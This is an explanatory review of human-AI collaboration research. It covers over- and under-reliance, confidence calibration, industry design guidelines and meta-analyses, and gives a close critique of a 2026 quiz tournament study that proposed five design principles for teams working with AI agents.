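# Design guidelines for human-AI collaboration: confidence scores, grounded explanations, control over when the AI takes part, and performance feedback

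## What goes wrong when people work with a fallible AI?

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system both contribute to one task. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside a computer-vision model's output, or a student asks a chatbot a question and decides whether to believe the reply. The person usually makes the final decision. Since both make mistakes, the result depends heavily on how well the person chooses between their own judgement and the AI's.

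Designers have tried to improve that choice through the interface. They show a confidence score next to the AI's answer, or an explanation that cites the material in front of the user. They also let users control when the AI takes part, and show them how often it has been right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) presents these features as five design principles, drawn from a quiz tournament between mixed teams of experienced players and AI agents. Whether the features help depends on which errors they prevent and which others they cause.

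### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a person answers a question, sees an AI's answer to it, and then gives a final answer. The person's first answer and the AI's answer can each be right or wrong, which makes four cases. The table shows invented counts for one person answering 100 questions.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Questions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
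| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | | 100 | 69 | 31 |

Reliance is what a person does with an AI: letting it act, or adopting its answer. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, above all when the person was right beforehand. Under-reliance means failing to follow the AI when it is right and the person is wrong. Both make most sense as conditional rates, with only the relevant cases in the denominator:

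Over-reliance rate = P(person switches to the AI's answer | person right, AI wrong) = 2/10 = 20%

Under-reliance rate = P(person does not adopt the AI's answer | person wrong, AI right) = 9/30 = 30%

The same errors occur on 2% and 9% of all 100 questions. These percentages would change with the difficulty of the questions even if the person behaved the same way. Many papers instead report how often people avoid these errors. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for relative self-reliance, which is 8/10 here, and relative AI reliance, which is 21/30. Gor and colleagues reported 1.7% over-reliance and 3.9% under-reliance in their tournament.

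Researchers count reliance errors in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found 10 that used conditional measures of this kind. Another 10 took what they call the traditional view, which ignores the person's first answer and counts any wrong final answer as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and under-reliance if it was right. On that count, the person in the table over-relies in 22 of 30 cases (73%) and under-relies in 9 of 70 (13%), so over-reliance now appears to be the main problem even though the behaviour is the same. The traditional count is weak because it attributes to the AI 20 errors that the person had already made alone.

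Simple agreement is also a poor measure of reliance, because in 40 of the 100 cases the person ends up with the AI's answer without having relied on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that avoid this problem. Switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. Weight of advice, used for numerical answers, is how far they move towards the AI's answer. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI's 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Both measures require the person to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and neither measures whether the change was a good one.

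### Delegation, adoption and trust

In the running example, the person sees the AI's answer before deciding whether to accept it. Accepting an answer this way is called adoption. Delegation means letting the AI act without first seeing its output, as when a player allows an AI teammate to answer the next question. Someone deciding whether to delegate has only the topic and the AI's past record to go on, while someone deciding whether to adopt can also inspect the answer, its confidence score and any explanation. Gor and colleagues observed both decisions in the same players, which they say earlier work rarely did.

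Delegation can also go wrong in both directions, but the errors are harder to count because when only the AI answers, nobody knows what the person would have said. Sometimes software does the delegating. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the example of content moderation, where a model removes obviously prohibited posts and passes ambiguous ones to a human.

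Trust differs from reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it depends on trust but also on workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own ability. A hurried operator may accept advice they distrust, or lack the time to switch on a system they trust.

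*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendation. The self-reports therefore account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. If users say in a questionnaire that they trust a new interface more, that is weak evidence that they use it better.

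### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good or bad in two separate respects. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A perfectly calibrated AI satisfies, for every confidence level c that it states,

P(correct | stated confidence c) = c

so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one: 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

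A confidence score can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and it can separate them without being calibrated. The AI in the table is right on 70 of 100 questions. If it attached "70%" to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the score would be useless for finding the 30 errors. Nalisnick and colleagues call this marginal calibration, the weakest form. If the AI instead stated 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one, a user who knew to reject anything below 97% would catch every error, but a user who took the numbers at face value would accept them all.

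Calibration lets the person in the running example compare the AI's confidence with their own. If they are 60% sure and the AI's 80% confidence means it is right 80% of the time, they should normally switch to its answer. Discrimination determines how much they can learn from the AI's confidence about this particular question. Lee and See similarly distinguish between how well a person's trust matches the machine's abilities overall (calibration) and how sensitive that trust is to differences in those abilities (resolution). Someone may know how accurate an AI is on average without knowing when to doubt it.

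### Misuse and disuse

Concern about both kinds of error predates modern AI. In a 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on a machine "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". Misuse can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Lee and See illustrate it with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, Lee and See cite operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers.

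Automation bias is a common explanation for misuse. People treat a machine's output as a substitute for checking, and so overlook evidence against it. Experts are also susceptible. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on the safety of AI in healthcare, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians.

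Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Raees and Papangelis link it to people's belief in their own ability and their view that the system's advice is inferior. Disuse can also result from false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley say are more likely when designers ignore how rare the event is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of normal checks, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. An operator who learns from experience to ignore that alarm will still miss the real fault.

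### How often does the team beat both of its members?

Complementary performance means that a human-AI team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. This is a stricter test than whether the AI helped. The person in the table improved from 50 alone to 69 with advice, but the AI alone scored 70, so the team fell short of complementary performance. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a team may reach an answer that neither member first proposed. The team could then correctly answer some of the 20 questions that both got wrong, which would raise the ceiling on its score.

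*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard reference for how often this happens, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly affected team performance.

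That result is now partly out of date, because the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly used non-generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2022–23 studies taken alone showed no overall effect in either direction, which hints that the loss was already fading.

Newer evidence does not support that hint. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. Teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second comparison rests on 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the difference to −0.20. The paper is a preprint, and AI agents did the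 searching, screening and data extraction, with the authors checking 30 papers at each stage. This time explanations were associated with larger gains over humans alone, but the authors treat that analysis as exploratory.

Averages of this kind also hide differences between teams and between experiments. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers on "human-AI teams" into five types so different that they doubt whether findings carry over from one to another. Experimental design may matter too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from 2024 and found that only 10 had told participants in any condition whether answers were right. When participants got explanations without that feedback, teams did clearly worse than their better member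 (g = −0.31). When they got both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), though its interval included zero. No experiment in the set varied feedback at random, so the difference could have other causes.

People working with an AI sometimes outperform both people alone and the AI alone, which is called complementary performance. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with a language model's help scored about 10% above the better of the human-only and AI-only baselines.

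### Why a more accurate AI is not enough

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that, on average, human-AI teams did better than either member alone when the human was stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was less accurate than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are weak at a task are also weak at telling when the AI is wrong.

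Leaving aside questions that both get wrong, the team beats the AI only if the person correctly refuses its advice more often than they mistakenly refuse it. In the table's invented counts, there are 8 correct refusals and 9 mistaken ones, so the team scores 69 and the AI 70. In a second invented case, the AI is right on 85 questions. Working alone, the person would be right on 5 of the 15 it misses and wrong on 40 of the 85 it gets right. If their over-reliance stays at 20% and their under-reliance at 30%, correct refusals fall to 4 and mistaken ones rise to 12. The team's score improves to 77, but it is now 8 points behind the AI instead of 1. To match the AI, the person would have to cut under-reliance from 30% to 10%. They could also score 85 by accepting all of the AI's advice, but then their over-reliance rate would be 100% and they would contribute nothing.

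Physicians working with an AI can score lower than the AI does alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. Better workflows can narrow the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, an AI system set the clinician's assessment beside its own and commented on where they differed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different statistically from the teams' scores.

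Improving an AI can lower the performance of the human-AI team, as happened in a user study by Bansal and colleagues that Nalisnick and colleagues cite. This could happen, for example, if users who learned where the old version fails keep overruling the new one there and miss the errors it makes elsewhere.

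## Which design guidelines have been proposed?

Advice on designing for a fallible AI goes back more than 25 years, and large software companies wrote much of the best-known guidance. It covers when a product should state its confidence, explain a result or let users switch the AI off. Researchers have tested whether designers understand this advice and whether users prefer products that follow it. These tests don't show whether following the advice reduces reliance errors.

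### From Horvitz's principles to Microsoft's 18 guidelines

In 1999, Eric Horvitz published principles for "mixed-initiative" interfaces, in which either the user or the software can take the next step. An email program might add a meeting to the calendar unprompted, or wait until the user asks. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) summarises several of his principles. Users should be able to call on the AI themselves, and its actions should depend on its confidence about their goal. Designers should also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting against those of waiting for the user.

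Horvitz turned that last principle into a method of calculation. In a simplified form, suppose that acting saves the user B seconds if they wanted the action and costs them C seconds if they did not. If p is the probability that they wanted it, the software should act only when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

If the email program saves the user 20 seconds when it is right and wastes 60 when it is wrong, it should add the meeting only when the probability that it is right is above 75%. This rule depends on the program's confidence matching how often it is right. A program that is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time will add the meeting and waste an average of 12 seconds of the user's time.

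Twenty years later, Amershi and colleagues, a mostly Microsoft team that included Horvitz, tried to merge the scattered advice into one list. They collected 168 candidate guidelines from company guidance, public articles and research papers, and checked the industry material against products and customer feedback. They grouped the candidates into 35 concepts, then removed those that were too vague ("build trust"), too narrow ("establish that the bot is not human") or not specific to AI, which left 20.

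Eleven team members then looked for examples of the 20 guidelines in real AI products. They merged those that overlapped, split those that combined several instructions, and dropped some that they could hardly find in any interface. The resulting 18 guidelines are short instructions that begin with a verb, grouped by when they apply: at first use, during interaction, when the AI is wrong, and over time.

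Eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to principles in Horvitz's paper. The team left out his cost-benefit calculation because they excluded advice that developers would have to build into the model itself. They also merged "informing the user when to take control" into a broader guideline, "scope services when in doubt", under which an AI that is unsure what the user wants should ask or do less. So the final list has no separate guideline on when a person should take over from the AI.

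### What the tests of Microsoft's guidelines measured

To test the list, Amershi and colleagues recruited 49 design practitioners through mailing lists at a large software company. Each examined an AI feature in one of 20 popular products, such as a route planner or a voice assistant. For every guideline, they looked for places where the product followed or violated it and rated how clearly the guideline was worded. After the team removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 responses remained: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral examples and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply. The team then reworded nine guidelines, and a panel of 11 experts preferred the new wording for eight of them.

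The test showed that practitioners could recognise the guidelines in real products and mostly understood them. It did not measure whether the products' users made better decisions. A product can also satisfy a guideline without helping anyone decide. For example, one participant judged that a music app clearly applied "make clear how well the system can do what it can do" because it used the phrase "we think you'll like". A listener can infer from this phrase that the app may be wrong, but not how often or about which songs.

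Participants frequently found violations of three guidelines they considered relevant: make clear how well the system works, make clear why it did what it did, and provide global controls. One participant complained that a navigation app labeled its route the "best" without giving the criteria. The products were therefore weak on confidence, explanation and control, which are also the main topics of the principles Gor and colleagues proposed in 2026.

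Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, later tested the guidelines on users. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft. The study included 18 experiments, one for each guideline, with 1,300 crowdworkers in total. Participants read short descriptions of two fictional office products, one that followed the guideline and one that violated it. Some read about an AI that performed well and others about one that performed less well. Participants then chose the product they preferred and rated both on measures such as trust and perceived quality. Two of the experiments failed because the descriptions did not make the difference noticeable enough.

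In the other 16, participants generally rated the products that followed the guideline as more useful and better to use, according to *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), which reports 1,043 participants. The AI's performance substantially changed the effect of only one guideline, "learn from user behavior". How much participants liked the other guidelines therefore depended little on how well the AI worked, whereas relying on an AI appropriately depends heavily on whether it is right.

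Some participants preferred the product that violated the guideline, most often because they worried about privacy or trust. Li and colleagues cite evidence that attitudes in surveys of this kind predict behaviour. However, participants only read about the products and never had to decide whether to accept an answer, so the experiments could not detect over-reliance or under-reliance.

### Where the company guides agree and differ

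Google and Apple published their own guides around the same time as Microsoft. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared the 2019 editions of the three guides in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*. Microsoft's contained 18 guidelines, Google's 113 and Apple's 59. Google's *People + AI Guidebook* also covers training data and model design, while Apple's guide concentrates on the interface and cites no research or data. Only Microsoft explained in detail how it developed and evaluated its list. Wright and colleagues left out IBM's guide, which Li and colleagues cite as an example of guidance on the fundamentals of AI and machine learning.

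The table summarises what each company advised in 2019 on the features most relevant to reliance.

| Feature | Microsoft | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Make clear how well the system works | Decide whether to show confidence at all, then choose a category, a list of alternatives or a number | Translate confidence into familiar concepts; use numbers where people expect them; generally hide low-confidence results |
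| Explanation | Make clear why the system did what it did | Explain what matters, use examples and tie explanations to the user's actions | Avoid jargon; keep stated reasons for a result factual |
| Control | Provide global controls; make the AI easy to call up, dismiss and correct | Balance control with automation; learn when people want to keep control; allow opting out | Help people control their information; make corrections easy |

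Google, Apple and Microsoft all advise designers to set realistic expectations, give understandable reasons and let users correct mistakes. Their guidelines differ most on confidence. Wright and colleagues' full list has six confidence guidelines from Google, six from Apple and none from Microsoft. They put Microsoft's closest guideline under users' expectations.

Apple advises designers to hide low-confidence results, but only where confidence values correspond to the quality of results. If the scores separate right answers from wrong ones poorly, hiding the low ones removes many correct answers too. Apple also tells designers to find out what their confidence values mean before choosing how to show them. This comes close to asking for calibrated confidence, although Apple uses "calibration" to mean setting up a feature for a particular user. None of the 12 confidence guidelines covers a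 user who has to compare scores from several AIs.

The advice on control has more to do with personal data and corrections than with whether the AI should take part in a task. Wright and colleagues classified Microsoft's guideline "provide global controls" under privacy. The guideline covers both what an AI monitors and how it behaves, but Amershi and colleagues illustrate it with a photo app that lets users turn on location history so it can group pictures by place. A quiz player deciding whether an AI should answer history questions needs a different kind of control.

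Microsoft has kept its list at 18 guidelines. In September 2026, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, the web page that presents the list to designers, still described them as "evidence-based best practices". The phrase fairly describes how the team compiled the list from earlier research and tested its wording, but it would mislead a designer who took it to mean that the whole set had been shown to improve decisions.

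### How designers use the guides

Designers often use these guides to persuade colleagues as well as to design products. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 practitioners from 23 product teams about Google's guidebook. The practitioners used it to teach themselves and others about AI, to give designers and engineers a shared vocabulary, and to win support for their proposals. One product manager said a recommendation was a "stronger pitch" when it was tied to a guideline. User researchers cited the guidebook much as they would a literature review.

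This gives the guides more authority than the tests justify. A team that adds explanations because a guideline recommends them may assume that someone has already checked whether explanations help users catch errors.

The interviewees reported that the guidebook had improved their products, but several found the effect hard to measure. They mostly looked at adoption, satisfaction, engagement, task completion and time to resolve a problem. These measures can improve while users' reliance on the AI gets worse, because a user who accepts every answer, including the wrong ones, will finish quickly and may be satisfied.

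The interviews cannot show how common these practices are, because all 31 interviewees already had experience with the guidebook and 16 worked at Google. Two of the study's authors had also helped develop industry guidelines, though neither conducted the interviews.

Many interviewees also found general advice hard to apply. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, often with examples from their field. One designer said that a voice assistant should deal with uncertainty by repeating back what it heard, while a chatbot should offer several options. A guideline such as "show confidence" can therefore mean different things in two products, and evidence for one version may not support the other.

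### Five principles for teams with AI agents

The 2019 guides came out before today's chatbots, and Amershi and colleagues tested theirs on features such as email filters and product recommendations. Generative AI can draft, revise and answer at length, so users have many more points at which to step in. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) reviewed 134 papers on people and AI making things together. They sort controls into those that act on the user's input, the AI's actions, its output and the feedback it receives. They argue that neither Horvitz's principles nor Microsoft's guidelines specifies how such controls should divide the work between the person and the AI.

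Gor and colleagues address part of that gap for AI agents built on language models. In their quiz tournament, each team worked with two AI agents. The five principles are:

- **Calibrated confidence:** put the scores of different AIs on one standard scale, so that a user can compare them.
- **Grounded explanations:** point to something visible in the question, such as a particular clue, instead of offering abstract reasoning. Use calibrated scores in place of hedging words such as "probably".
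- **Strategic control:** let users switch the AI on or off by topic or difficulty, so that they decide when it takes part as well as whether to follow its advice.
- **Collaboration feedback:** show how the AI has done so far on each kind of task, for example "AI helped on 8/10 science questions".
- **Expert adoption:** draw skilled users' attention to the AI's strengths on the kinds of question where they themselves struggle.

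Each principle except the last has a fairly close predecessor in the older guides, as the table shows.

| Principle from Gor and colleagues | Nearest older guideline | What the new version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Microsoft: "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do" | A score for each answer, on a scale that means the same thing for every AI |
| Grounded explanations | Microsoft: "Make clear why the system did what it did" | A reason that the user can check against the material in front of them |
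| Strategic control | Microsoft: "Provide global controls" | Separate switches for different topics or levels of difficulty |
| Collaboration feedback | Google: "Help users calibrate their trust" | A running record from the user's own work with the AI, broken down by topic |
| Expert adoption | Google: "Find the intersection of user needs & AI strengths" | Prompts for an individual user during the task, where Google's advice helps a company decide what to build |

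The new versions are more specific, which makes them easier to test. A researcher can test "cite a clue from the question" by comparing explanations that cite a clue with explanations that cite nothing, whereas testing "make clear why" requires first deciding what counts as an explanation. The hedge in the music app counted as a clear application of Microsoft's guideline, but it would not meet the principles of Gor and colleagues.

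A specific principle is also more likely to be wrong in a new setting. Expert adoption aims to make people follow the AI more often, because under-reliance was the more common error in the quiz tournament. The same encouragement could have made matters worse for the clinicians mentioned earlier, who were misled by biased AI advice. The summary in the paper's appendix recommends highlighting the AI's strengths wherever users struggle, while the main text adds the condition that the AI's confidence should be high. The main text's version is safer, but only if the confidence scores are reliable.

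The five principles are recommendations drawn from observed play. Gor and colleagues did not randomly vary confidence scores or explanations, and they call for experiments that do.

### What users ask for

Users tend to say they want both explanations and control. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reports a survey of 179 students on online degree programmes, who rated 12 possible features of AI recommender systems from 1 to 5. The paper appeared online in 2026, but Drzyzga presented it at a conference in 2023, so the answers do not reflect experience with AI since then.

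The students cared most about knowing which criteria had led to a result, with a median rating of 5. Ten features had a median of 4, including an explanation, given as a percentage, of how far a result applied to the user, settings that users could adjust in advance, the ability to influence a result afterwards, and a way to restore the original settings. Only one item, that a result should at least match the user's view of themselves, had a median of 3, and 26 students did not rate it.

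These ratings are a weak guide to priorities. The students could rate every feature as important without having to choose between them, and Drzyzga notes that opinions often varied widely around the median. The students also rated general statements, because the study dashboard that prompted the survey did not yet exist.

The survey did not examine decisions, and a feature that people want may not help them decide. A student who asks for the criteria behind a recommendation may be reassured by them and accept a bad recommendation more readily. A control that students rate as only moderately important might prevent many errors. The students wanted explanations and percentages, but neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Such wishes are still a reason to offer a feature, because people may be entitled to know why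 a system treated them as it did, even when knowing does not make them more accurate.

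## What did the quiz tournament behind the five principles show?

The five principles come from two quiz tournaments that University of Maryland researchers ran in June 2025, one in person and one online. Gor and colleagues recorded how 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with AI agents over 24 games. The teams scored far higher with the AIs than without them, and both kinds of reliance error were rare. The evidence for individual principles is weaker, because some of it comes from a dozen decisions or fewer and the researchers never varied the interface to measure its effect.

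### The players, the agents and the draft

The players had from one to more than seven years of experience in competitive quizzes, with an average of 3.2, and several had appeared on national game shows. Each team had up to three players. The top three teams in each tournament won between $50 and $150.

Developers built the AI agents for a four-week open competition. Each agent had two parts, one for each type of question in the game, and the organisers kept the best eight pairs. The paper's figure of 16 agents may count the two parts separately. Some agents sent a single prompt to one model, while others passed the question through up to four models that proposed, checked and scored an answer. The agents used models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, all from 2025 or earlier, and answered between 30% and 80% of the tournament's questions correctly. Newer models would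 probably get more of these questions right, so teams would have fewer chances to over-rely on them and would lose more by refusing advice.

Before each round, each team chose two AI teammates in a "serpentine" draft, which lets weaker teams choose first. With four teams, the lowest-scoring team would pick first and eighth, and the highest-scoring team fourth and fifth. Players saw only nicknames such as "RodeRunner" and "Magicarp", so they had to judge from play which agents were good.

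The question writers targeted known weaknesses of people and of AI. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, the organisers' summary, describes a music question about Clara Schumann on which AI systems confidently named Liszt or Chopin while the humans waited for more clues. The AIs did better by more than 20 percentage points on 45% of the 420 bonus questions, and the humans did better by that margin on 11%. Most workplaces don't choose tasks to expose different weaknesses in people and AI, so teams there would have less to gain from working together.

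QANTA's published player list includes one name that matches one of the paper's co-authors and two that match question writers thanked in the paper. If any of these players had seen questions beforehand, the human scores would be too high.

### How a game worked

Each game had 20 rounds, and each round began with a "tossup", in which a moderator read out clues from hard to easy and any player or AI could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points. A wrong one lost 5 points if it came before the end of the question, and it also shut the whole team out of that question.

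An AI that interrupts a question too early can therefore hurt its team. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the right answer was Christ. Its team immediately muted it, so it couldn't answer tossups for the rest of the game.

A right answer to a tossup won the team a "bonus", a set of three linked questions worth 10 points each. The AIs could advise on these even if the team had muted them. For each question:

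1. The players agreed on a first answer without help. It earned no points, and they did not learn whether it was right.
2. They saw an answer from each of their two AIs, with a confidence score and a short explanation.
3. They gave a final answer, which could be their own, an AI's or a new one. A wrong answer cost nothing.

One bonus question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. Their atomic numbers are 5 and 9, so the answer is nitrogen, number 7, which the team gave. RodeRunner then answered carbon with 93% confidence. Its reasoning was correct, but it made an arithmetic error. Magicarp answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The players kept their answer and scored 10 points. If they had followed the higher confidence score, they would have switched to the wrong answer.

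Recording the first answer lets researchers count reliance errors directly. Gor and colleagues say that this isolates the causal effect of the AI, but the second stage also gave the players more time to think. A comparison group that discussed each question twice without AI would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the extra time.

### Muting the AI

Muting an AI is a decision about delegation, so Horvitz's cost-benefit rule applies if we count points instead of seconds. When no human on the team would have answered, leaving the AI on is worthwhile if its chance of being right is above 5/(10 + 5), or one in three. AI answers to tossups were right about 71% of the time, compared with 80% for human answers. The average AI therefore earned points for its team, and muting made sense mainly when the AI was weak or a human was likely to answer correctly anyway.

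Gor and colleagues estimated how many tossup points each team would have scored if it had left its AIs on throughout. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting them. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much and missed out on right answers from its AIs. The researchers also calculated how much a team could have gained from muting if it had known every question and every AI answer in advance, and the teams achieved 79% of that gain.

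These estimates leave out bonuses. Teams got about 82% of bonus questions right, so a bonus was worth about 25 points on average, more than twice as much as the tossup that earned it. Including bonuses could change which mutes appear helpful. The researchers also could not know whether a human would have answered correctly after an AI's early mistake.

The mutes were poorly timed compared with perfect foresight. Of roughly 150 muting decisions, 9% (about 14) came at the best moment, 73% (about 110) too late and 18% (about 27) too early. Muting late is a form of over-reliance, since the AI keeps answering when it should not, and muting early is a form of under-reliance. The early mutes came 9.8 questions too soon on average, about half a game.

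The paper also reports that the average mute came 3.4 questions early, and suggests that teams gave up on their AIs too soon. That average cannot be right, because the early mutes contribute only 0.18 × 9.8 = 1.8 questions to it and the late ones reduce it. If the average was actually 3.4 questions late, the late mutes would have been about 7 questions late on average, which fits the other figures. The teams' main mistake would then be waiting too long to mute a bad AI.

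Teams muted most often after an AI had recently done badly. They also muted up to 30% more on difficult topics such as music and spatial reasoning, and left the AIs on for literature and military history. The principle of strategic control is based on these patterns. But each game had its own theme, so teams could adapt to the topic with a plain on/off switch, for example by muting an AI in the music game. The tournament therefore cannot show whether separate switches for each topic would have helped.

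### How accurate were the teams?

The teams nearly doubled their accuracy on bonus questions after seeing the AIs' answers. The counts below are the paper's percentages multiplied by its 1,440 bonus decisions.

| Whose answer | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The humans' first answer | 42.8% | 616 |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% | 855 |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% | 1,117 |
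| Anyone's: the humans or either AI had it right | 81.2% | 1,169 |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% | 1,176 |

This is a clear case of complementary performance. No method of choosing between the two AIs' answers could score above 77.6%, so the humans must have contributed something. The paper's statistical test treats the decisions as independent although only nine teams made them, but that can't account for a gain as large as 39 percentage points.

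The final score is slightly above 81.2%, so teams sometimes found an answer that nobody had proposed at first. Since they also lost about 50 questions through reliance errors, they must have found roughly 57 such answers to finish 7 ahead. Gor and colleagues say this happened in 5.5% of the cases where neither the humans nor the AIs were initially right, but 5.5% of those roughly 271 cases is only 15. If the percentage refers to all decisions, the result is 79, which is closer to 57 but still does not match.

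In some of these successes, the team may have found the right answer in an AI's explanation, because an AI can mention it there while giving a different answer as its guess. Marking may also account for some, because software judged the AIs' answers while human judges checked answers for the study. If the software wrongly rejected an AI's answer, a team that adopted it would seem to have found it independently.

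The total of 1,440 bonus decisions is puzzling. Only a correct tossup answer wins a bonus, so the 387 tossup responses in the data could have led to at most 1,161 decisions. The 24 games would produce 1,440 only if a team played every bonus in every game.

### How often did teams rely on the AI wrongly?

In the paper's detailed breakdown, the over-reliance rate is 1.7% of 666 decisions, or about 11 errors, and the under-reliance rate is 3.9% of 998 decisions, or about 39 errors.

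Those denominators are too large. They add up to 1,664, more than the total number of decisions in the study, and they include many decisions in which the error could not have happened. According to the accuracies above, the humans were wrong and an AI was right in only 81.2% − 42.8% = 38.4% of decisions, or about 553, so the under-reliance rate is 39/553, about 7%. A chart in the conference version of the paper, where Gor and colleagues report slightly different results throughout, gives a similar rate, with 36 errors in 514 cases.

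The over-reliance rate also rises, to 4.5%. All 11 errors came from the 245 decisions in which the humans were right and the two AIs disagreed, so at least one AI was wrong. Under-reliance is still more common, but the difference is less striking than in the headline figures.

Both rates are low partly because many of the decisions were easy. In about half of them, the players had no answer or little confidence in their own, and they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. A wrong answer carried no penalty, so they had no reason to refuse. One team liked to say "AI, take the wheel" when it did this, which gave the paper its title. A doctor or lawyer with no answer of their own may do harm by accepting a bad suggestion, and often has another option, such as ordering a test or asking a colleague.

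Decisions were harder when players were sure of a wrong answer. A researcher who knew quiz tournaments watched the recordings and judged how confident each team was. Confident teams made only 178 of the 998 decisions but accounted for 30 of the 39 cases of under-reliance. They failed to adopt the right answer 17% of the time, compared with 1% for unsure teams.

Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces* reports that the researchers had expected players to rely too heavily on AIs more accurate than themselves, and were surprised by how rarely this happened. Skilled players often trusted their own knowledge over a conflicting AI answer, and were frequently right.

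The count may miss some cases in which an AI misled a team. If one player has the right answer but the team submits a different one, the study records the humans as wrong, so nothing that happens next can count as over-reliance. QANTA describes a question whose answer was Luxembourg City. Teams had discussed Luxembourg but moved towards Bonn and Brussels after the AIs suggested them. Unless Luxembourg was a team's official first answer, the 1.7% does not include that team's mistake.

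The principle of expert adoption is based on under-reliance being a more common error than over-reliance. The paper says that strong teams are especially prone to under-reliance because expertise makes people overconfident. One strong team under-relied and one weak team over-relied, while middling teams had the best balance. But the paper also reports that highly skilled players were better calibrated than less skilled ones. Nine teams are too few to settle how skill affects reliance.

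### When one AI agrees with a wrong answer

Under-reliance was most common when one AI repeated the humans' mistake and the other AI had the right answer. Teams failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of 31 such cases (64.5%), which made up about half of all under-reliance in the tournament. When the players were confident from the start, they kept the wrong answer in 17 of 21 cases.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In the conference version, Gor and colleagues report 57.6% in the introduction and 60.7% later, and a chart shows 18 of 25 cases, or 72%. All three figures are many times higher than the overall rate.

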